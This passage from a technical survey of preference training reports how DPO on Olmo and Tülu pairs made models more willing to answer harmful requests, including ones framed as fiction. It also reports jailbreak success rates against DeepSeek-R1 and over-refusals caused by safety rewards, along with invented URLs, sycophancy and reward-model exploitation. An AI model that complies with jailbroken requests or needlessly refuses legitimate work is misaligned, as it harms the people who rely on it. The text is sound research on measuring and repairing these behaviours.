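*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tested a reward based only on the Brier score, starting from the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B. On trivia questions similar to those used in training, the calibration error of the model's stated confidence fell from 42.0 to 15.7 percentage points. The probability that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 52% to 83%. On grade-school mathematics, which was not part of the training, that probability rose from 54% to 67%, but the calibration error stayed at about 33 points.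 *RL-ARC* (2026) extends this approach by also using the confidence the model expresses about its reasoning.

Unlike phi-4's training, the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* doesn't teach a model to abstain. A wrong answer with zero confidence incurs no penalty, so the best policy is to answer every question and report low confidence in weak guesses. Someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough to show an answer to the user. Moon's experiments suggest that a cutoff chosen on one kind of question may not suit another. A cutoff based on the models' assessments of their own answers, calibrated on TriviaQA and set at 75%, did worse on PopQA than always abstaining.

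## Refusals: what Olmo's preference data taught by accident

DPO on the preference pairs for Olmo 3 Instruct made models less likely to refuse harmless requests. It also, presumably unintentionally, made them more likely to comply with harmful ones, including requests set in fiction or posed as hypotheticals.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, traced the change to particular preference pairs. Their method predicts what DPO will teach a model before training starts. They work mainly at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks. Goodfire is building the method into a commercial product, according to *Predictive Data Debugging*, its shorter account of the same work.

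### Reading the pairs before training

The method examines the dataset through the SFT model, before any DPO. As a model reads an answer, it forms an internal state at each token, a long vector that mixes many concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each of these vectors as a combination of a few "features", here about 128 out of 65,000. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as religious doctrine or the stock phrases of a refusal. The analysis then has five steps:

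1. Run both answers in each of the 259,842 pairs through the SFT model, and record the share of tokens on which each feature is active.
2. Group features that tend to be active together. This produced 814 groups.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics according to the concepts in either answer. The sorting ignores which answer won, because otherwise the next step would only rediscover it.
4. Within each topic, score every feature +1 if it is active on more than 1% of tokens in the chosen answer only, −1 if in the rejected answer only, and 0 otherwise. Average the scores over each feature group.
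5. Subtract the average for the rest of the dataset, so that a general difference, such as longer chosen answers, does not look like a lesson about one topic. Discard results whose sign differs between two halves of the data.

Suppose a group has ten features associated with refusing. In a typical pair on some topic, one is active only in the chosen answer, four only in the rejected answer and five in both. The score is (1 − 4)/10 = −0.3. If the average score elsewhere is zero, DPO should make the model refuse less often on that topic.

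To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Olmo's SFT data and then ran DPO on the pairs. They ran the models from before and after DPO on prompts from the preference dataset and measured how much each feature group had changed. The predictions explained about 90% of the variation in these changes (R² = 0.9). A variant of the method starts from a type of prompt and identifies what the chosen answers to it have in common. Its R² was 0.58, perhaps because many prompt groups cover only about 0.1% of the data and barely affect the model.

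The R² of 0.9 is high, but the test prompts came from the training data, so it doesn't show how well the method predicts answers to unfamiliar requests. It was also measured on Llama, not Olmo.

### Compliance preferred to refusal

The analysis flagged pairs in which the chosen answer complies with an unsafe request and the rejected one refuses. Many of the prompts use a fictional setting to make the request seem legitimate. To see how such pairs affect a model, Bhalla and colleagues compared SFT and DPO checkpoints of four models. They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B on the Olmo pairs, and Tülu 3 70B on its own set of about 337,000 pairs. They ran DPO themselves, starting the Olmo and Tülu runs from the official SFT checkpoints.

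The table also includes two of the repairs they tried. All figures are percentages. "Harmful answers" is an average over several safety benchmarks, and lower is better. "Harmless answered" is the share of harmless WildJailbreak prompts that the model answered. "Ability" is the average score on 17 tests of reasoning, mathematics and science.

| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | DPO, 5% of pairs removed | DPO, reward shaping |
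|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful answers | 15.7 | 21.7 | 15.6 | 4.0 |
| | Harmless answered | 88.8 | 98.8 | 96.0 | 84.4 |
| | Ability | 40.4 | 43.4 | 42.9 | 42.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | Harmful answers | 12.0 | 13.2 | 5.8 | 1.4 |
| | Harmless answered | 89.6 | 98.0 | 93.2 | 80.4 |
| | Ability | 54.1 | 62.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Harmful answers | 9.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| | Harmless answered | 90.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.4 |
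| | Ability | 58.8 | 69.8 | 68.8 | 68.9 |
| Tülu 3 70B | Harmful answers | 7.4 | 19.7 | 5.0 | 0.3 |
| | Harmless answered | 88.4 | 97.6 | 94.0 | 85.6 |
| | Ability | 50.7 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 63.1 |

Ordinary DPO raised ability by 3 to 12 points and increased harmful answers in all four models. The increase in harmful answers was slight for Olmo 3 7B, at 1.2 points, and largest for Tülu 3 70B, at 12.3.

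This is unsurprising given how the developers built the pairs. None of the ratings behind Tülu 3's pairs measured whether an answer was harmful. In Olmo's Qwen pairs, the large model's answer was always the preferred one, so if the large model complied and the tiny model refused, the pair favoured compliance.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) has published its own account of the finding and attributes part of the lost safety to such pairs. Ai2 points out that Goodfire could trace the problem only because the pairs, intermediate checkpoints and training recipes are all public. Most developers release none of these, so outsiders can't tell whether those developers' preference data has the same fault.

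### Removing pairs or reweighting them

The repairs rely on a "refusal direction" in the SFT model's internal state. To find it, Bhalla and colleagues averaged the state over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, then took the difference between the two averages. An answer's refusal score s is the highest value any of its tokens has along this direction.

The simplest repair removes the 5% of pairs in which the rejected answer's score exceeds the chosen answer's by the most. These are the pairs that most clearly favour compliance over refusal. Reward shaping keeps every pair but adds the scores to the loss:

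L = − log σ( β(Δ(chosen) − Δ(rejected)) + λ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) )

The scores are in standard deviations, and λ is negative. The formula works like the length correction described earlier, with refusal in place of length. Suppose λ = −2 and the chosen answer complies, scoring two standard deviations lower than the rejected refusal. The added term is +4, so the pair's weight at the start of training falls from 0.5 to 0.02 and the model learns almost nothing from it. If the refusal is the chosen answer instead, the term is −4 and the weight rises to 0.98. Reward shaping can therefore strengthen refusals beyond what the labels support, whereas removing pairs only removes existing signal.

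Both repairs reduced harmful answers to the SFT level or below and kept most of the gain in ability. Reward shaping had the larger effect on refusals. The 7B and 8B results somewhat overstate how well the repairs work, because the team tried several settings and reported the best. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the team tried only one setting of each repair, and both still worked.

A third repair, activation steering, pushes the model's internal state away from refusal while it trains on some of the chosen answers. The model should then learn a stronger tendency to refuse to compensate for the push. On Tülu 3 70B, this lowered the rate of harmful answers only from 19.7% to 17.9%, while steering on the rejected answers instead lowered it to 8.8%. Bhalla and colleagues suspect that the model learned to work around the steering on chosen answers, because steering afterwards had less effect on its refusals.

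They also tried inoculation prompting, which adds to the training prompt an instruction to produce the unwanted behaviour. The aim is for the model to associate the behaviour with that instruction instead of adopting it generally. They dropped the method from the safety experiments because it gave no consistent improvement.

### Dead fish and invented links

The analysis found one genre of fan fiction in the Olmo pairs in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the nearby fish with the smell. The chosen answers contain the scene in detail, while the rejected ones are polite refusals. A developer would think to test for harmful answers, but not for how a model responds to requests for this genre.

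A full story is far more than 100 tokens longer than a one-line refusal, so the length cap on chat pairs should have excluded these examples. But some of the prompts also require a title in angle brackets or a number of placeholders, so the developers may have counted them as instruction-following data and not applied the cap to them.

After DPO, Llama wrote such stories more enthusiastically. Its average score for the genre's typical elements rose from 3.26 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale. Removing the whole group of prompts, about 0.3% of the data, did not lower the score, which was 3.91. Bhalla and colleagues then found a much larger group of similar stories in the SFT data. DPO had apparently strengthened a habit the model already had, and other pairs that reward fiction could do that just as well.

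When people asked for resources on sensitive subjects, chosen answers tended to include links. Llama learned from this to make its answers look well sourced, and the number of web addresses it invented in answers to 100 such prompts rose from 37 before DPO to 412 after. Removing 9,732 pairs with links in the chosen answer reduced the number only to 354.

In physics, chosen answers often begin by praising a confused question. On nonsensical physics questions, the model's praise for the user rose from 1.32 to 2.18 on a seven-point scale, and the strongest reward shaping reduced it to 1.80. Broad tests of sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery) showed little change after DPO, so they would not have detected this increase.

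These repairs had much less effect than the ones for refusals. Bhalla and colleagues argue that a habit tied to one kind of prompt is hard to separate from related habits elsewhere in the data. For example, a model that learns to praise people's questions in general will also praise their physics questions.

### The same problem in OLMo 2

An earlier study, Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found a similar problem in OLMo 2 7B. The SFT model refused certain harmful requests with or without a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The DPO model refused the plain requests but often complied when the instruction was included. In one example, it complied in 95% of attempts with a word limit and in none without one.

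To find the responsible pairs, the researchers collected 150 prompts on which the two models differed in this way. For each prompt, they passed both models' answers through the SFT model and subtracted its average internal state on the refusal from its average internal state on the harmful answer. They averaged these 150 differences to get a probe, a direction that represents the change in behaviour. They then computed the same difference, chosen minus rejected, for each of the 378,000 training pairs and ranked the pairs by how closely their differences aligned with the probe.

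At the top of the ranking were requests for crude or harmful content, often with detailed instructions on tone and format. In these pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers changed the data in three ways and repeated DPO from the SFT checkpoint each time:

| Change to the preference data | Fall in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
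| Swap chosen and rejected in those pairs | 78% |
| Remove all pairs with an answer from any of four source models | 84% |

Swapping the labels probably worked better than removing the pairs because each swapped pair trains the model to refuse. Swapping also slightly lowered the score on grade-school mathematics, but removing the pairs did not.

The 84% figure needs more caution. Twenty models supplied the answers. If they all appeared equally often, removing four would discard more than a third of the pairs, so part of the fall may come from less preference training. The researchers also tried four ways of ranking the source models, and each gave a different set of four, so it is hard to tell which models were responsible.

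Ranking the whole dataset with the probe cost about $30. Scoring each answer for toxicity with GPT-5 mini cost $500 and identified the pairs less well, except when the researchers removed only a small number of them.

### Filtering the SFT data instead

Removing a few pairs can undo something a model learned from DPO, but Rosser and Lee report in a July 2026 post that removing a few examples mostly does not do the same for SFT. They trained the 7B Olmo 3 base model, using a low-cost method, on 25,000 examples from the SFT data for Olmo 3 Think. They then tried to remove seven behaviours, including bold formatting, giving both sides of an argument, telling people that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests.

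For each behaviour, they ranked the examples in several ways, removed the top 10% or 25% and retrained the model. Only refusal reliably fell more than when they removed the same number of examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% did not make the model use the phrase less. Deleting every bold marker from the data did not reduce the share of answers that used bold.

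Training on programming problems alone also brought out most of the behaviours, but again not refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the examples most associated with refusal to the programming data, the model began to refuse again. They suggest that the base model had already learned a general assistant manner, because the last part of its pretraining included reasoning and instruction data. Almost any SFT data would then bring out that manner, but the model would need examples of refusing to learn to refuse.

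The ranking methods did work when the researchers planted bad data. Training on a mix of 6,000 examples of risky financial advice and 6,000 harmless ones led the model to give broadly misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. A language model that read and scored every example found 97% of the bad ones, and removing the examples it flagged reduced the rate of misaligned answers to zero. However, the model from this small training run gave usable replies to only 49% of the test prompts, compared with 98% for the released SFT model, so a full run might respond differently to filtering.

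The two lines of work agree that refusal responds to a targeted change in the data at both stages. They seem to disagree about formatting, but they tackled different problems. Bhalla and colleagues were undoing an increase that DPO had just caused. They could bring bold text, tables and emojis back to roughly their SFT levels by leaving the relevant tokens out of DPO training, although suppressing one format usually suppressed others too. Rosser and Lee were trying to remove a habit that the base model probably already had.

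### Olmo 3's own safety scores

Ettinger and colleagues measured a milder change in the safety of Olmo 3 Instruct. Higher scores are safer.

| Olmo 3 Instruct | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

On Bhalla and colleagues' overall safety score, DPO lowered the 7B model from 87.4 to 83.0 and the 32B model from 90.4 to 81.5. The 32B model became less safe in both sets of results, though by different amounts, while the results for the 7B model conflict.

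The choice of tests may explain some of this. Bhalla and colleagues leave the harmless WildJailbreak prompts out of their safety score. If they were included as a sixth test, the 7B model's score would fall by 2.3 points instead of 4.4, because DPO made the model much better at answering them. An average that gives credit for answering harmless requests can therefore stay level while a model becomes more likely to answer harmful ones.

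Reinforcement learning did not reliably reverse the losses. It restored 0.6 of the 3.2 points the 32B model had lost, but lowered the 7B model's score by 2.3 points.

Olmo 3 Think's safety scores, by contrast, rose after DPO and again after reinforcement learning in both the 7B and 32B versions. The 7B version's score went from 65.8 after SFT to 67.7 after DPO and 70.7 after reinforcement learning. DPO therefore does not necessarily weaken refusals, although the Think models started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

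### Needless refusal

In the Goodfire runs, training on preference pairs also reduced needless refusals. The four SFT models answered 88% to 90% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, which resemble jailbreaks. After ordinary DPO, they answered 98% to 100%.

DPO increased all four models' willingness to answer harmless requests more than harmful ones. Llama's odds of answering a harmless prompt rose about tenfold, from 8:1 to 82:1, while its odds of giving a harmful answer rose by only half. For Tülu 3 70B, the odds rose about fivefold for harmless prompts and threefold for harmful ones. These comparisons are rough because the harmless and harmful prompts come from different sets of tests.

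Bhalla and colleagues favour reward shaping, which left the fewest harmful answers. At the settings in the table, however, reward shaping also made three of the four models answer fewer harmless prompts than they had after SFT, and Olmo 3 7B dropped from 89.6% to 80.4%. Removing 5% of the pairs left every model better than its SFT checkpoint on both kinds of request, though Llama improved by only 0.1 points on harmful ones. A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones might reasonably prefer to remove pairs or use weaker reward shaping.

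The refusal direction measures how much an answer resembles a refusal, not whether the refusal is warranted, so a strong setting also rewards needless refusals. For example, in one pair from the OLMo 2 data, the chosen answer declines to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme, and the rejected answer writes it. The probe ranked this pair among the least responsible for harmful compliance, so filtering kept it. Removing the highest-ranked pairs slightly increased needless refusals in OLMo 2, and so did swapping their labels.

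None of these repairs adds preference pairs chosen to teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from similar harmless ones, by preferring a refusal for the former and an answer for the latter. AdvGame, described earlier, comes closest, but it made Llama answer fewer harmless WildJailbreak prompts than before. Llama had already answered nearly all of them, so it had little room to improve, whereas the Goodfire models could still gain about 10%.

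## Reinforcement learning without a DPO stage: DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, scores very well on chat benchmarks although its training includes no DPO. A companion model, R1-Zero, learned only from rewards for correct answers in a set format, and its output was hard to read and mixed languages. R1-Zero skipped both SFT and preference training, so these flaws don't show that skipping preference training alone leaves a model unrefined. DeepSeek made R1 readable with SFT and with preference rewards during reinforcement learning. A model can therefore become polished without a DPO stage, though R1 still learned from preference pairs.

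DeepSeek first described both models in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a later article in *Nature*, gives scores for the checkpoints between stages. These show roughly which stages made the model's answers more polished.

### R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero both start from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters. For R1-Zero, the team went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. A program rewarded correct final answers and checked that the reasoning was between the right markers. The team avoided learned reward models because a policy can exploit them during a long training run. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

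The algorithm, GRPO, shows why readability did not improve along with accuracy. For each problem the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer with reward r gets an advantage:

A = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose the policy writes four answers in the right format, and two are correct. One correct answer is entirely in English, and the other switches to Chinese halfway through. Both get an advantage of +1, so training reinforces the mixed-language answer as strongly as the English one.

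The KL penalty did little to preserve the base model's style. According to the supplement to the *Nature* article, the team periodically replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The penalty therefore limited how fast the policy could change, but not how far it could eventually move from the base model.

R1-Zero's style changed during training, with words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" becoming five to seven times as frequent in its reasoning. Its answers to the user gave only the final result, with no explanation. R1-Zero scored 46.6 on the instruction-following test IFEval, compared with 58.6 for the base model. Training on correctness alone may therefore have made the model worse at following instructions about form, although the two models may have needed different prompts.

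### The four stages of R1

For R1, DeepSeek added two rounds of SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning. Guo and colleagues call the three intermediate checkpoints Dev1, Dev2 and Dev3.

1. SFT on a few thousand worked solutions produced Dev1.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, with an extra reward for keeping to one language, produced Dev2.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples, starting again from the base model, produced Dev3.
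4. Reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general prompts, with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness, produced R1.

R1-Zero generated draft solutions for stage one. The team kept those that were correct and readable, and annotators rewrote some in a conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked its versions. DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing chat model, helped tidy the text and translated reasoning that was in the wrong language.

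The supplement describes the motive as mainly "product-driven", because users find first-person reasoning more engaging. R1 therefore uses "I" more often than R1-Zero, which tended to use "we" or no pronoun. DeepSeek concedes that this style may lead people to trust the model too much.

In stage two, the language reward is the share of words in the reasoning that are in the target language, and it is added to the accuracy reward. If 70% of the words in the mixed answer in the example above are English and both wrong answers are entirely in English, the rewards are 2 for the clean correct answer, 1.7 for the mixed one and 1 for each wrong answer. The advantages of the two correct answers become about 1.3 and 0.6, so training now favours the clean one.

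The effect is larger on problems the model has already mastered. If all four answers are correct but two mix languages, those two get an advantage of −1 and the other two get +1. Without the language reward, all four would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from the problem. Dividing by the standard deviation makes a modest difference in language count as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

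DeepSeek tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on R1's first-stage SFT data. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during reinforcement learning. With it, the model kept to one language and did about as well in mathematics but slightly worse in coding. Because the two runs differed only in the reward, this is the project's clearest evidence on readability. SFT on readable examples had not been enough to keep the reasoning in one language, but fixing this took no preference pairs, because a program could compute the reward by counting words.

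All the reinforcement learning prompts were in Chinese or English, and even with this reward, R1 may reason and reply in English when a user writes in another language.

For stage three, the team collected about 600,000 correct reasoning examples, mostly from Dev2, and discarded reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, factual questions and other general tasks. Some of these came from V3's SFT data, and V3 also wrote reasoning for some of the tasks. Since V3 had been through SFT and reinforcement learning, R1 may have picked up some results of V3's preference training by imitation.

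### Where the chat scores rose

The last column gives V3's scores for comparison. V3 comes from the same base model but answers without long reasoning.

| Measure | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 | V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 LC | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 | 70.0 |
| Arena-Hard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 | 85.5 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 86.1 |
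| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 | 39.2 |
| LiveCodeBench | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 | 36.2 |
| GPQA | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 | 59.1 |

Stage two improved reasoning the most, raising the AIME score by 15 points and the LiveCodeBench score by six. It raised the AlpacaEval score by only 5.7 points and lowered the Arena-Hard score by 3.8. The final stage added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval and 16.7 on Arena-Hard, but less than two on each of the three reasoning tests.

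Each SFT round started again from the base model, so the columns are not successive versions of one model. Guo and colleagues describe Dev1's lower AIME score as a partial loss of reasoning ability, but Dev1 never went through R1-Zero's reinforcement learning. R1 was trained from Dev3, which was fine-tuned directly from the base model, although much of Dev3's training data came from Dev2.

The base model has no published chat score, so R1-Zero has to serve as the unrefined starting point. On AlpacaEval, R1 scores 62.9 points higher than R1-Zero. Dev3, which had only SFT, scores 37.4 points higher than R1-Zero, which is 59% of that gain, and the final stage added the other 41%. On Arena-Hard, the split is 57% and 43%.

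These shares slightly understate the final stage's contribution, because a win rate cannot exceed 100% and each point is harder to gain near the top. Dev3's odds of winning a comparison are 5 times R1-Zero's on AlpacaEval and 2.7 times R1-Zero's on Arena-Hard. The final stage then multiplied the odds by 4.3 and 3.9, respectively. By this measure, SFT and the final stage contributed about equally.

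R1-Zero is also an unusually weak starting point. It had no practice with conversational prompts, and on reasoning problems the part of its reply meant for the user was only the final answer. The judge saw only that part, so some of SFT's apparent contribution may come from teaching the model to write an explanation at all. Because the judge never saw the reasoning, the chat scores don't measure whether it became easier to read.

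### Preference rewards in the last 400 steps

The final stage lasted 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400. It trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs, about a quarter as many as Tülu 3 8B or Olmo 3 Instruct 7B used for DPO. V3 labelled the pairs, and the team kept the chosen and rejected answers comparable in length, for a similar purpose to Olmo's 100-token cap. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, while the harmlessness model also scored the reasoning.

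The first 1,300 steps presumably resembled stage two. If they changed the chat scores as much as stage two did, the last 400 steps would account for about 20 points on each benchmark. This estimate is rough because the two stages started from different checkpoints and may have differed in length. The reward models also came with new conversational prompts, and training on those may have helped independently.

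The Arena-Hard score may exaggerate the improvement. V3 labelled the preference pairs using that benchmark's judging prompt, which favours helpful, relevant and concise answers, so training rewarded R1 for the same qualities that the benchmark measures. However, GPT-4 Turbo, not V3, judged the answers on the benchmark, and R1's AlpacaEval score rose even more in this stage.

A week after its release, R1 shared first place with OpenAI's o1 and a Gemini model on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. That ranking used "style control", which tries to remove the influence of length, formatting and tone, so it is good evidence that people liked the substance of R1's answers but weaker evidence about their style.

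DeepSeek had reason to use preference rewards for only a short time. In one run of about 700 steps, the helpfulness reward model's score kept rising while the policy got worse at competitive programming. A researcher quoted in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* says that people's reading preferences are too subjective to be an ideal target for reward-based training. R1's chat scores suggest that such rewards can still help a great deal if developers use them briefly and late in training.

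DeepSeek's training software supports DPO, which could have used the same 66,000 pairs. Running DPO on Dev3 with those pairs would have shown whether R1's improvement depended on reinforcement learning or could have come from the pairs under either method.

### Missing SFT or missing preferences

Dev2 is a better test than R1-Zero of the effect of skipping only preference training. It went through SFT and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, without a reward model. As the claim about skipping preference training predicts, Dev2 is far better than V3 at mathematics (74.0 against 39.2 on AIME) but worse at chat (55.8 against 70.0 on AlpacaEval and 73.2 against 85.5 on Arena-Hard).

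Data could also explain the gap, because Dev2's SFT used a few thousand examples focused on reasoning, while V3's covered many general tasks. Dev3 had some of V3's general data and still trailed V3 by eight points on AlpacaEval and ten on Arena-Hard. This makes it more likely that preference training explains part of V3's lead, but the two models also differ in the rest of their data and in whether they reason before answering. The Olmo 3 ablation isolates the effect of DPO much better because it compared the same model with and without it.

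The comparison between R1-Zero and R1 also leaves it unclear whether making a model's output readable weakens its reasoning. R1-Zero scores higher on GPQA and on problems from China's 2024 high school olympiad, where it leads 88.1 to 78.8. But DeepSeek used about 101,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero and 41,000 to train R1, so the difference may come from the amount of training. The language-reward experiment, which controlled for this, showed only a slight loss in coding.

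### Refusals

The harmlessness reward seems to have made R1 refuse some questions it could have answered. In the final stage, its score on English SimpleQA rose from 24.9 to 30.1, but its score on the Chinese version fell from 66.9 to 63.7. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the low Chinese score to refusals after safety training, and reports that the model could exceed 70% without that training.

In DeepSeek's own tests, however, 25.2% of R1's answers to risky questions were unsafe, compared with 17.6% of V3's. When the team added jailbreak instructions, the figures rose to 85.9% for R1 and 36.4% for V3, though the official service adds a separate filter that blocks most of these answers. R1 was therefore too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others, but these tests cover only the finished model, so they don't show which stage was responsible.

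R1's sequence of stages is no longer DeepSeek's latest recipe. The company's V4 model uses distillation from several specialised teachers, according to Lambert.

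## Pipelines that move or replace the stage: Llama 4, Ministral 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash

Meta and Mistral have moved DPO to the end of the pipeline, after reinforcement learning. Another recipe, in which one model learns from several specialist teachers, spread in 2026 and has no DPO step of its own. Like DeepSeek-R1, most of these models still learn from preferences at some stage. There is little evidence that DPO works better at the end, but good evidence that training on newly generated answers works better than training on a fixed set of pairs.

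### Llama 4: DPO after reinforcement learning

Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) without online reinforcement learning. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, Meta ran six rounds in which it used a reward model to filter sampled answers for SFT and then applied DPO. For Llama 4, released in April 2025, Meta changed the order to light SFT, then online reinforcement learning, then light DPO.

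Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) explains that SFT and DPO "can over-constrain the model", so that it explores less during reinforcement learning and ends up less accurate, particularly in reasoning, coding and mathematics. Suppose that only an unusual approach solves a problem, and that the model tries it 5% of the time. In a group of 16 answers, the chance that at least one uses it is 56%. If SFT and DPO cut that rate to 0.5%, the chance falls to 8%, and most groups contain no correct answer to reward.

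Most of the detail Meta gives is about SFT. It removed more than half of the SFT data as too easy, and 95% for Behemoth, its largest model. It published no comparison of DPO before and after reinforcement learning. In the Olmo 3 ablation, by contrast, DPO raised the chance of finding a correct answer in up to 32 attempts and led to a better final model. Both accounts could be right, because Olmo's pairs were meant to improve reasoning, and one round of DPO may constrain a model much less than the six rounds Llama 3 went through.

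Meta used the final DPO step to handle "corner cases related to model response quality" and credits it with a good balance between intelligence and conversational ability, but doesn't report scores from before and after the step. Its one headline chat result, a Chatbot Arena rating of 1417, is for an "experimental chat version" of the model, so it is poor evidence for what the step achieved.

### Online DPO in Ministral 3

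Mistral's Ministral 3 models have 3, 8 or 14 billion parameters. *Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes two pipelines. The Instruct models go through SFT and then online DPO, with no other reinforcement learning. The Reasoning models go through SFT, then reinforcement learning with GRPO, then online DPO.

Online DPO replaces the fixed dataset with pairs that the model writes as it trains. Mistral's version follows the same steps as Calandriello and colleagues' online IPO, in which a separate model estimates the probability p that the first of two new answers is better, and the loss weights both possible labels accordingly. With h = Δ(first) − Δ(second), the loss is in essence

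L = − p · log σ(βh) − (1 − p) · log σ(−βh)

This loss is lowest when σ(βh) = p, so the gap has a finite target of log(p/(1 − p))/β. At β = 0.1 the target is about 8.5 for a 70% preference and 46 for a 99% one. A near tie therefore barely moves the model, but an overconfident judge does damage, which is presumably why Mistral adjusts the judge's temperature to calibrate its probabilities. (Mistral also rescales the loss to make it less sensitive to β, so these targets are only illustrative.)

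Sampling fresh answers from the policy exposes faults that might never appear among the rejected answers in a fixed dataset from other models. Small models sometimes repeat themselves endlessly, for example, and Mistral automatically marks any such answer as the loser.

Liu and colleagues report that online DPO matched human preferences significantly better than SFT alone or offline DPO. They applied it to the Reasoning models because these were weaker in conversation, as reasoning models often are. They gave the judge only the final answer, without the reasoning. Scores on chat benchmarks rose substantially for the 14B and 8B models. The 3B model did not improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so Mistral released that version.

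These gains came on top of a reinforcement learning stage that already covered general chat. In that stage, a judge model checked each answer against a list of criteria written for the prompt, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Comparing answers apparently still helped, possibly because it can pick up differences in manner that the list leaves out, though the extra training may have helped too.

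Mistral also tried to improve the Instruct models at science and mathematics by adding long reasoning examples to their SFT data. Scores rose, but ordinary replies began to include backtracking and internal monologue, which Mistral considered unnatural for a chat model.

### Offline and online DPO compared

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how much it matters that answers come from a recently updated model. In their setup at Meta, one copy of the model generates answers while another trains, and the generating copy receives the trained copy's latest weights every s training steps. DPO is fully online when s = 1. In offline DPO, the generating copy is never updated, so all the answers come from the starting model. Training with intermediate values of s is "semi-online".

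All runs started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the mathematics runs, a program checked the answers, and each preference pair had one correct and one incorrect answer. In the chat runs, the prompts came from WildChat, and a reward model picked the best and worst of several answers.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 LC, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | AlpacaEval 2 LC, GPT-4o as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
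|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 58.5 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO delivered 56% of online DPO's gain in mathematics and between 24% and 46% of its gain in chat. Online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the answers only every 100 steps did not reduce performance. The DPO formula was therefore not the cause of offline DPO's smaller gains, since the same formula matched GRPO when the answers came from a reasonably recent version of the model.

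Fresh answers also seem to prevent likelihood displacement. In the mathematics runs, the chosen answers did not become much less likely, and adding a likelihood term to the loss did not help. In Leng and colleagues' offline experiments, training with several losses had improved the model with that term but collapsed without it.

The chat gap may be somewhat inflated, because the reward model tended to score long answers higher and answers generally grew longer during the online and semi-online runs. Lanchantin and colleagues chose checkpoints by a length-normalised reward to limit this, and AlpacaEval corrects for length, but neither removes the effect entirely. Meta had also already trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT and DPO, so the experiment doesn't show what offline DPO adds straight after SFT.

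The offline pairs also differ from those in several recipes described earlier because they contain only the starting model's own answers. Delta learning, for example, uses answers from a much stronger model and a much weaker one. Such pairs carry information that the starting model lacks and might narrow the gap, but this experiment did not include them.

### Chat first or mathematics first

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained one model on both tasks in different orders, using online DPO throughout. This is a rare direct test of whether preference training should come before or after training on checkable answers. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.

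| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 LC | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Both at once | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |

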